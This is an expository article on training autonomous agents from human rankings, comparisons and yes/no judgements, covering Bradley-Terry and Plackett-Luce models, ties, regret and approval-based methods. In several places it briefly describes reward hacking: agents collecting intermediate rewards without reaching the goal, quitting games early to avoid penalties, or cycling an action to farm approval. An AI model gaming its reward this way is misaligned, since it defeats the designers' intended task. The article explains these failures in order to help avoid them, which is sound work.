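# Learning from Human Rankings and Yes/No Judgements of Autonomous Behaviour

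## What evaluators are asked and how their answers train an agent

People can train an autonomous system, such as a robot arm, a simulated walker or a software agent, by judging what it does. A person watches one or more attempts at a task and says which went better, how good an attempt was, or whether it succeeded. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its later attempts receive better judgements. Most research on the subject belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that developers also use to train the language models behind chatbots.

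Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At every step, the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward. A trajectory is the record of one whole attempt, a segment is a short clip from a trajectory, and the outcome is the state in which the attempt ends. Evaluators are the people who judge the system's behaviour.

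Normally a designer writes the reward as a formula. This is easy for chess, where the rules define a win, but hard for housework. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the formula has to work from the robot's sensor readings and a rough version often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list cases of this, including agents that collect intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to escape penalties. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but few people can steer a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own, and a system that learns by copying struggles to outperform the demonstrator.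 Judging behaviour is easier, because someone who can neither program nor steer a robot arm can still see whether a cup ended up in the rack.

### Five attempts at one task

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup in a dish rack, and an evaluator watches five attempts:

- The arm lifts the cup and sets it in the rack (the clean success).
- The arm drops the cup on the counter, picks it up again and racks it (the drop and retry).
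- The arm racks the cup but knocks over a plate on the way (the toppled plate).
- The arm lifts the cup, drops it and stops (the lift and drop).
- The arm never reaches the cup.

The dropped cup stays intact and within reach, and the plate does not break.

Real recordings also mix good and flawed behaviour. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) labelled about 2,300 recordings of robots handling objects, drawn from 23 sources. The robot completed the task in 58% of them, but 38.9% of these successes involved a harmful event, a retry or both. In 61.2% of the failures, the robot made partial progress.

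### The forms of question

A yes/no judgement gives one of two answers about one attempt. "Did it succeed?" splits the five attempts into three successes and two failures, and records nothing else about them. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) criticises success rates in general for this, because they count a smooth success the same as one with repeated attempts, and a failure at the last step the same as one that made little progress. A second question, "Did the robot drop or knock over anything?", recovers some of the lost information. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots, combines success and safety in this way to get four classes. The clean success is then a safe success, the drop and retry and the toppled plate are unsafe successes, and the lift and drop is an unsafe failure.

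The attempt that never reaches the cup counts as a safe failure, and on the safety question alone it ties with the clean success. *MANIGUARD* therefore pairs the count of safe failures with a measure of how often the robot engaged with the task at all. *SafeStage* (2026) similarly warns that a policy can keep its violation rate low by rarely acting.

A rating grades one attempt on its own, on a fixed scale. If the scale measures progress on the task from 0 to 100, all three racked cups get 100. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven universities run two policies on the same task, give each a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred and write down why. The evaluators regularly gave both runs the same score but still clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved more swiftly or confidently. A rating of overall quality could separate the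 three successes, but the evaluator would have to apply the scale consistently from one attempt to the next without a reference point.

In a comparison, the evaluator sees two attempts and picks the better one, so each attempt serves as an anchor for judging the other. Many systems also offer the options "equally good" and "cannot compare". As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, people find comparisons easier to give than ratings, but each answer carries little information. It doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether the winner was any good. The attempt that lifts the cup and drops it may well beat the one that never reaches it, though both failed. Evaluators may also overlook real differences. Navasardyan and colleagues looked at pairs of successful runs that RoboArena's evaluators had called equivalent. A score that deducts points for retries and harm reproduced only 35% of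 those ties, while a score based on progress alone reproduced 83%. An evaluator who can declare a tie might well call the clean success equal to the attempt that drops the cup and retries.

A ranking puts three or more attempts in order. Ranking the five gives all ten pairwise comparisons at once, but it takes more mental effort and still doesn't show how large the gaps are or which attempts succeeded. The evaluator must also choose between the drop and retry and the toppled plate, which depends on whether they mind fumbling more than disturbing the kitchen. In a small test by Navasardyan and colleagues, a reviewer ranked 10 to 15 attempts in each of three tasks and always put successes above failures. Among the successes, the order correlated much more strongly with the number of retries (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with the severity of harm (0.27). That pattern would favour the toppled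 plate, though one reviewer is weak evidence for how people in general rank.

A checklist breaks the judgement into specific yes/no questions and combines the answers. For *SC3-Eval* (2026), annotators marked separately whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it, and did this for each object. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), evaluators ticked off milestones ("robot grasped the apple") and failures ("robot dropped apple"), and the task-completion score was the share of milestones reached.

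Navasardyan and colleagues go further and turn their labels into a grade from 0 to 5. A completed task starts at 5, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the share of milestones reached. Minor harm subtracts 0.5 and severe harm subtracts 2. The deduction for retries is 0.5 for one or two and 1 for three or more. A failure that the robot could no longer correct subtracts another 1. An attempt that makes any progress gets at least 1 point. With two milestones, "cup lifted" and "cup in the rack at the end", the drop and retry scores 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the lift and drop scores 4 × ½ − 0.5 = 1.5. The toppled plate scores 4.5. Had the plate broken, the harm would count as severe and the score would fall to 3, below the drop and retry. The weights therefore determine a ranking of these attempts that no evaluator has stated. The grade also leaves out anything not on the list, such as speed,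 which reviewers in the same study mentioned among their reasons.

The table gives plausible answers for the five attempts under each form.

| Question | Clean success | Drop and retry | Toppled plate | Lift and drop | Never reaches cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: is the cup in the rack at the end? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Yes/no: did anything get dropped or knocked over? | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
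| Rating of progress, 0–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | about 50 | 0 |
| Comparison with the clean success | – | worse or tied | worse or tied | worse | worse |
| Ranking | 1st | 2nd or 3rd | 2nd or 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Checklist grade, 0–5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

### Outcome and conduct

Some of these questions concern only the outcome. An evaluator could answer "Is the cup in the rack?" from a photograph taken at the end. Others concern the robot's conduct along the way, and answering them requires the whole trajectory. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines rules for conduct that link one moment to another, such as keeping a grasp stable until release, or touching nothing clean after raw food until the gripper has been sanitised. A robot can break either rule and still leave a kitchen that looks perfect in the final frame.

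The word "success" can fall on either side of this line, and data collections define it differently. RoboArena's evaluators could count a goal as reached even if the robot later undid it. Navasardyan and colleagues require a lasting goal to hold at the end of the recording. If the instruction were "lift the cup", the lift and drop could pass under the first definition and fail under the second. One of their other sources, a collection of assembly attempts called REBOOT, groups recovered attempts with failures, so the drop and retry would count against the robot there. Their grades agreed with RoboArena's preferences on 91% of pairs where one run succeeded and the other failed, and the mismatches came from such differences in definition.

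Short clips help an algorithm learn which moments people liked, which a single judgement of a whole attempt does not show. But an evaluator who sees only a clip has to guess at the outcome. A two-second clip of the arm raising the cup, for example, looks much the same whether the cup ends up in the rack or on the counter.

### Two routes from answer to training

The direct method uses the evaluator's answer itself as the training signal. An evaluator can act as the reward function, approving or disapproving each attempt as it happens. A robot arm trained this way can't learn until it gets a verdict, and reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A less demanding variant uses existing recordings and trains the policy to imitate the attempts that got a "yes".

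Selecting attempts by success alone keeps successful attempts that include fumbles. Navasardyan and colleagues tested the effect of this with a simulated robot that puts objects in a basket. They trained one policy on successful attempts and another on the attempts with the highest grades, using the same amount of data for each. With about 12,000 video frames, the policy trained on successes completed 91.4% of new trials and did some harm in 40.1%, while the policy trained on top grades completed 95.9% and did some harm in 31.9%. With 47,000 frames, the two policies performed almost equally well. The simulator computed the grades from exact positions and contact forces, so the experiment measures the value of the extra detail when it is recorded without error.

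The second route uses a reward model, a network that learns to predict evaluators' judgements and then scores behaviour that no evaluator has seen. This makes human judgement practical at scale. Christiano and colleagues trained agents with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with their environment. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general procedure as a loop, which for the cup task runs as follows.

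1. The arm makes some attempts, close to random at first, and a computer stores the trajectories.
2. A program picks material to show the evaluator, for example two segments. Many systems choose cases where the reward model is most uncertain, so as not to waste the evaluator's time.
3. The evaluator answers, and the answer joins a growing dataset. Systems commonly treat a tie as an even chance for either side and discard pairs that the evaluator could not compare.
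4. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the answers so far. For comparisons the usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another. For yes/no answers the network can instead estimate the probability of a "yes", which makes it a success classifier.
5. The arm makes many more attempts. The reward model supplies the reward at each step, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to collect more of it.
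6. The new attempts go back to step 2.

The arm can keep practising against the current reward model while answers come in, so it and the evaluator need not work at the same pace. Returning to step 2 matters because the policy changes. Early on, the evaluator sees mostly attempts that never reach the cup, so a reward model fitted to those has no examples of toppled plates to learn from.

The choice of route also affects how much harm a wrong answer does. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, argues that errors tend to average out when a score is used only to select among existing recordings. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that the score overrates. If evaluators keep missing the toppled plate, the reward model will learn to ignore plates, and training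 won't teach the policy to avoid them.

### Agreement and correctness

Reliability can mean that evaluators agree with one another or that their answers are correct. Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, for example when two people both fail to notice the plate.

Researchers measure agreement between evaluators far more often than accuracy, because agreement needs only a second opinion. For the study of large behavior models, a separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world attempts. Their answers differed from the originals on 2.31% of the success verdicts and 6.25% of all checklist questions. Each discrepancy suggests that someone made a mistake, but the figures don't measure how often both groups made the same one. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance, also compare evaluators only with each other.

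Annotators could plausibly make the same mistakes as each other. In a study by Navasardyan and colleagues, two annotators compared 200 pairs of attempts and agreed on 88%. When the researchers reviewed the pairs where the annotators' choices conflicted with the checklist grades, they found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked brief retries or harmful events.

The grades are not ground truth either, because a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, drafted the labels behind them, and people reviewed half of those labels with the model's draft in view. Wan and colleagues find the same gap across the field, where researchers nearly always test automatic judges against human labels but seldom report the humans' error rate.

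Checking whether an answer is correct requires a source of facts independent of anyone's impression, such as a simulator that stores the exact position of the cup. Such a source can settle "Is the cup in the rack?" and, with more effort, "Did the robot touch the plate?", but not "Which attempt was better?". Two evaluators may both see everything that happened and still disagree about whether the attempt with the drop and retry was better than the one with the toppled plate, and no sensor can show which of them is right.

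## How rankings become rewards

A reward model has to output a number for each attempt, but evaluators who compare or rank attempts don't give one. Statistical models of choice address this by assuming that every attempt has a hidden score and that the scores determine how likely each possible answer is. Training looks for the scores that make the evaluators' actual answers as likely as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood.

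### One comparison

Suppose each attempt has a positive strength, and the odds that attempt A beats attempt B equal A's strength divided by B's. If A is three times as strong, evaluators pick it three times for every time they pick B, so A wins with probability 3/4. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so researchers write the strength as exp(r), where r is the score. The probability then depends only on the difference between the two scores:

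P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The likelihood of a whole set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

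loss = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

An answer adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scored the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point below. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer, so the answers it rated least likely change the scores most.

Only inconsistent answers across many comparisons can determine the size of a lead. If 73 of 100 answers favour A, the best-fitting lead is about 1. If all 100 do, no finite lead fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. A lead therefore measures how reliably evaluators choose A, not how much better A is. If every evaluator notices that one arm sets the cup down slightly straighter, the fitted lead will be large even though the advantage is trivial.

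### A full ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to three or more attempts. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the evaluator picks the best attempt of all, then the best of those left, and so on. At each pick, an attempt's chance is its share of the total strength still on the table. For attempts in the order 1, 2, …, K,

P(ranking) = the product, for k = 1 to K, of exp(r(k)) / (exp(r(k)) + exp(r(k+1)) + … + exp(r(K)))

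With two attempts, the Plackett-Luce model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With three attempts at racking the cup, suppose the clean success (A) scores 2, the drop and retry (B) scores 1, and the lift and drop (C) scores 0. Their strengths are the exponentials of these scores, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. A comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49.

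A common shortcut is to split the ranking into its three implied comparisons and multiply their Bradley-Terry probabilities, which gives 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 ≈ 0.47. The two figures are close, but the methods distribute probability differently, as the table shows.

| Outcome | Plackett-Luce | Product of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
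| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Circular answers | 0 | 0.127 |

Three independent comparisons between attempts A, B and C can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An evaluator who puts the three attempts in order cannot produce a circular result. Once the evaluator has placed A above B and B above C, A must also be above C, so the third comparison adds no evidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all three comparisons still treats it as a new observation. This double counting grows with the length of the ranking. A ranking of nine attempts implies 36 comparisons, which could come out in about 69 billion ways if they were independent, but nine attempts can be ordered in only 362,880 ways.

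### Training on all the pairs

The best-known system trained on rankings split into pairs is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, because this produced comparisons faster than showing two answers at a time. The reward model's dataset covered about 33,000 prompts, each of which yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

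When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting its training data at the expense of new cases. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on it up to eight times in that pass. The researchers then processed all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and divided the loss by the number of pairs. The overfitting stopped, and the network had to process each answer only once. The loss kept the same form, multiplying pairwise probabilities as if they were independent.

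In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare the full Plackett-Luce loss with the version that splits each ranking into pairs. They assume that evaluators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the score is a weighted sum of known features of the attempt. Under these assumptions, both versions converge on the true weights as rankings accumulate, but splitting wastes data, because with many rankings the full version has the smaller random error. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full version came closer to the true weights than the split version as the data grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine attempts than for rankings of four.

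Zhu and colleagues also prove that good estimates of the weights do not guarantee a good policy. They construct a choice among four options in which a policy that takes the highest-scoring option falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has learned from. This happens because the scores of options that rarely appeared in the comparisons are mostly error, so the policy tends to pick an option whose score is too high by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score fixes this, and the shortfall then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

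Later evidence for the full loss is mixed. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, report that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more data-efficient, but found that splitting the same rankings was faster to compute and worked better in practice. They also cite a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that when evaluators almost always give the same answer, a small change in one choice probability can greatly alter the predictions for other pairs, and that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive to this than Bradley-Terry. Katkuri and colleagues compared the two losses on simulated robot tasks, with an AI model doing the ranking, and neither was consistently better.

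### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula assigns no probability to a judgement of "equally good". Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their contractors to declare ties, then dropped the tied pairs from training. The common alternative, counting a tie as half a win for each side, pulls the two scores together. Another option is to give ties their own probability. Statisticians worked out two ways to do this decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both to language models.

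Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, makes winning harder:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

The number θ is at least 1, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the probabilities of the two possible wins. When θ = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When θ = 3, evaluators call two equal attempts a tie half the time, and if A leads B by 1, the probabilities are 0.48 that A wins, 0.11 that B wins, and 0.42 that they tie.

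Davidson's 1970 version gives a tie its own strength, proportional to the square root of the product of the two attempts' strengths. The probability of each outcome is its strength divided by the sum of all three. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends this to choices among several items, so a ranking can place the drop-and-retry attempt and the toppled-plate attempt joint second.

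*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that the learned leads are smaller than the true ones when people follow Rao and Kupper's model but the interface forces them to choose, so that they settle ties by a mental coin toss. In the example with θ = 3, A wins 68% of forced choices, and a Bradley-Terry model would infer a lead of 0.77 when the true lead is 1. Counting each tie as half a win for each side has the same effect on average.

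Dropping ties has the opposite effect under Rao and Kupper's model. A wins 81% of the decisive comparisons, which implies a lead of 1.47. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties does not distort the lead, because the decisive comparisons follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Whether InstructGPT's treatment of ties distorted its scores depends on how people decide that two answers are equal. Liu and colleagues could not examine this because they had no human data with ties and used language models to label ties instead.

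Dropping ties also removes the direct evidence that two attempts are nearly equal. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on a reward model for generated video, reports that a plain Bradley-Terry model often scores one video in a tied pair well above the other, as if people had clearly preferred it. The paper uses a loss that accounts for ties to keep the gap between those scores near zero.

### Scores without a zero point

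These formulas use only the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same rankings as 102, 101 and 100, so rankings cannot show whether the best attempt was any good. To give the scores a fixed reference point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

The missing zero point hardly matters for a language model that gives one answer and stops, but it can matter a great deal for a robot. Most systems that learn from clips assign a reward to every step and score each clip by the sum, called the partial return. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. But whole attempts may differ in length, so the constant can change which one has the higher total.

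Suppose the arm receives −1 per second and the attempt ends when the cup is in the rack. The best policy is to rack the cup quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the arm earns +1 for each second the cup stays out of the rack, so the best policy is never to finish. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish these two reward functions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this in general and reports that in its grid-world tasks, learning by partial return failed catastrophically without a special correction. The paper suggests that this problem partly explains why researchers often make every attempt the same length.

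### What the score of a clip stands for

Using partial return also assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards collected within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people consider where the clip starts and ends, and whether the decisions in it were good.

Stating the alternatives requires two quantities. V(s) is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect on average from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same total if the system first takes action a and then follows the best policy. For a clip,

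partial return = the sum of the rewards in the clip

change in expected return = partial return + V(end state) − V(start state)

regret = the sum over all steps of V(s) − Q(s, a)

A clip's regret is zero if every action in it was the best available, and positive otherwise. In each model, the probability that a person prefers one clip to another is the logistic function σ applied to the first clip's value minus the second's. Lower regret counts as a higher value.

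For example, two clips of the arm might each last two seconds and start with the gripper five seconds from the rack, with a reward of −1 per second until the cup is racked. The gripper moves towards the rack in one clip and away from it in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that answers will split evenly. The clip towards the rack has no regret and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the clip towards the rack. Knox and colleagues also give an example in which partial return favours the worse driving. One car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far.

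When actions have predictable effects, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed. The two differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a risky action gains 9 points half the time and loses 10 otherwise, while a safe action always yields 0. The risky action loses half a point on average, so the safe action is better, but the risky action looks better by its result when it happens to gain the 9 points.

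| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the rack | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Away from the rack | −2 | −4 | 4 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble that paid off | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Knox and colleagues use a gamble of this kind to show that preferences can fail to reveal the best policy. If the prize rises from 9 to 11, gambling becomes the better policy. But an evaluator who always picks the clip with the higher partial return would still rank the won gamble first, the safe action second and the lost gamble last, so even unlimited answers from this evaluator would not show which action the robot should take. An evaluator who goes by regret would reverse their judgement of the safe action when the prize rose, and the researchers prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify the best policies.

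This proof concerns how informative such answers would be, not how people actually answer. To judge by regret, an evaluator must recognise the best action, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task. The evaluator must also prefer a wise gamble that failed over a safe choice that lost nothing.

Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a grid, with rewards expressed as dollar amounts, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, preferences still varied with the start and end states, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. The regret model's advantage is real but small, and because moves in the game had predictable effects, the data cannot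 separate regret from change in expected return. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed the basis on which people judged in some settings by rewording the question.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if evaluators rank behaviour by regret but the algorithm assumes they rank it by partial return, the network learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. If the network learned it perfectly, the system would still choose the best action at each step. Errors in the learned advantage could lead it to choose worse actions, and an added constant could again reward the system for delaying.

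### Why choices among three reveal more than pairs

So far we have assumed that each attempt has one true score and that answers vary only because of noise. But evaluators may want different things, and those who value one attempt highly may also tend to value another highly. Economists call an item's value to one person its utility, and in this case they would say the two attempts' utilities are correlated.

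The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models both assume that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption can fail when two options are similar. Suppose two attempts fumble the cup in almost the same way and a third topples a plate. Half the evaluators mind fumbling more, half mind the toppled plate more, and all of them choose at random between the two fumbles. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50/50, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three attempts the same score, and the Plackett-Luce formula predicts that each will be the favourite of a third of the evaluators. In fact, half favour the attempt that topples the plate, and a quarter favour each fumble. Economists illustrate the same problem with a classic example about red and blue buses.

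*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limitation comes from the data as well as the model. The paper assumes a correlated probit model, in which each person's utilities for the items are drawn at random from a multivariate normal distribution. The distribution has an average for each item and a covariance for each pair, which measures how their utilities vary together. With three or more items, infinitely many distributions give the same probabilities for every pairwise comparison, so even unlimited pairwise data can't identify the true one. Either full rankings of three items or pairwise choices combined with best-of-three choices can identify it, up to a shift and a change of scale that don't affect any choice.

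Pairwise win rates alone can't determine the distribution because there are too few of them. With three items, the distribution has four free parameters after setting aside shift and scale, but there are only three win rates. With n items, there are n − 2 fewer win rates than free parameters.

The proof for three items is geometric. Only differences between utilities matter, so each person can be represented as a point on a plane, and the population as a cloud of points. Three lines through one point, one for each pair of items, divide the plane into six slices, one for each possible ranking. A pairwise win rate is the share of people on one side of a line. After a change of coordinates that makes the cloud round, this share determines the line's distance from the centre of the cloud but not its direction. The shares of people in the six slices also determine the angles between the lines.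 Together, the distances and angles determine the distribution. For more than three items, the proof combines the results for different triples.

The theorem concerns answers pooled over many people, and it rules out recovering correlations from win rates alone. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* likewise describes a method in which many people each rank three items and an algorithm merges the results into one model of the population. If there is only one evaluator, with fixed utilities, there is no variation between people to discover, and consistent answers to the three pairs give a ranking. In a group, each person's consistent answers also give a ranking if everyone answers all three pairs and the dataset records who answered what.

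If people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, most people prefer A to B exactly when A has the higher average utility. Pairwise data therefore show which item is better on average, but not which items appeal to the same people.

Even when a distribution can be identified in principle, doing so may take an impractical amount of data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm for which the data required grows only with the square of the number of items, and they prove that this growth is close to the best possible. But their bound also contains the factor 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. Since three items have six possible rankings, γ is at most 1/6, and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The actual requirement may be far smaller, so the bound doesn't help a project decide how many evaluators to hire.

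### Average scores when evaluators differ

Without the assumption that utilities are normally distributed, pairwise comparisons can give the wrong order even for average utilities. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) allows utilities to differ between people and tasks in any way within fixed limits. Each person's answers follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own scores, and the aim is to rank the options by average utility.

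Suppose 60% of evaluators score the toppled plate 2 points above the drop and retry, and 40% score it 4 points below. On average, the drop and retry is ahead by 0.4. But a lead of 2 produces a win 88% of the time and a lead of 4 raises that only to 98%, so the minority's stronger preference has little effect on the results. The toppled plate wins 54% of single comparisons. A population in which everyone slightly preferred the toppled plate would produce the same 54%, and adding more evaluators who each answer once would not distinguish the two populations.

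Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish the two populations. In the divided population, 47% of evaluators would choose the toppled plate both times, compared with 29% in the uniform one. With d answers per person, we can find the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ, where p is a person's probability of choosing the toppled plate. The average utility depends on the logarithm of p / (1 − p). No finite set of powers reproduces this logarithm exactly, but the error falls exponentially as d rises.

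Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility to be detected, so halving the gap adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities within the allowed range and averages them, can need four times as many, because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases the average. A method that draws the number of repeats at random needs only a constant number on average. In simulations, that average stayed between 1 and 2.24 as the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002.

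The result relies on repeated answers being independent. An evaluator who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it adds no new information. The analysis also assumes a known link between utility and choice that is the same for everyone, so it counts consistent answers as evidence of strong preferences. Someone who cares a lot about plates but answers carelessly would count as nearly indifferent. Maximising average utility is also only one possible aim. A project might prefer to follow the majority, in which case single comparisons give the right answer.

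### What such proofs can establish

Any model of choice that includes the correlated probit as a special case has the same problem with pairs, so collecting more pairwise win rates or using a larger network will not help. The positive half of the theorem applies less widely, because choices among three identify the distribution only if utilities are normal. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' efficiency result holds if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite 2016 work by Benson and colleagues that found many datasets violating that model's central assumption. When the model is wrong, the full loss and the split loss can converge to different scores, and the proof does not show which would train the better policy.

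These proofs also leave out the evaluator's effort. They count rankings or comparisons, so a ranking of nine attempts counts the same whether it took a minute or half an hour. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether lists are worth the effort.

The "true" scores in all these theorems are whatever drives the evaluators' choices, so even a perfect algorithm with unlimited rankings would reproduce any mistake that all the evaluators share.

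## How yes/no answers become training signals

To train on yes/no answers, an algorithm can record "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, but it also needs an assumption about what the 1 means. If an evaluator says "yes" as a robot arm closes its gripper on a cup, they may mean that the grip deserves approval, that no other grip would have been better, or that the arm is doing better than usual. Researchers have built training methods on each of these interpretations, and the same answers can produce different behaviour depending on the method.

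### Approval as something to predict

The obvious method counts each "yes" as a reward of +1 and each "no" as −1, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. This can go wrong because reinforcement learning maximises total reward, and people often approve of progress as well as completion. If the evaluator says "yes" every time the arm lifts the cup, the arm can get more reward by repeatedly lifting it and putting it down than by putting it in the rack. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier research had found such cycles.

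Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoid the problem by not adding up future rewards at all. They argue that an attentive evaluator has already considered where an action will lead, so the answer is a complete verdict on what the agent has just done. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), trains a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict the evaluator's signal h for taking action a in state s:

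error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

Each update shrinks the error, and the agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as setting the weight on future rewards to zero, which turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning, the simpler problem of fitting a model to labelled examples.

People take time to react, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions, weighting each action by the probability that the evaluator was responding to it. For a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread the signal evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the key press. If the evaluator gives no signal, the model doesn't change, because the evaluator may have stopped watching.

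Nine people trained agents to play Tetris in this way, using one key for approval and another for disapproval. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while programs that learned from the game's score had cleared five or fewer. After thousands of games, however, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines and outperformed the agents trained by people.

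### Evidence that an action was right

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as fallible evidence about whether an action is optimal. Suppose that the evaluator is correct with probability C, and that "right" leads "wrong" by Δ answers for a given action in a given state. Then

P(the action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds start even. Each "right" multiplies them by C / (1 − C), where C is the probability that the evaluator is correct, and each "wrong" divides them by the same number. If the evaluator is correct 80% of the time, that number is 4, so two more "right" answers than "wrong" ones give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

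If the evaluator's true accuracy is 60%, each answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same lead of two gives 0.69. An algorithm with C wrongly set to 80% would estimate that 6% of such actions are mistakes, when the real figure is 31%. With the correct value of C, the algorithm would need a lead of seven to reach 0.94.

The even starting odds also matter. In the games that Griffith and colleagues studied, the agent had four or five possible actions, and they assumed that only one was optimal. With four actions and no answers about the other three, an action with two more yes answers than no answers has a 0.84 probability of being optimal if the evaluator is 80% accurate, and 0.43 if the evaluator is 60% accurate.

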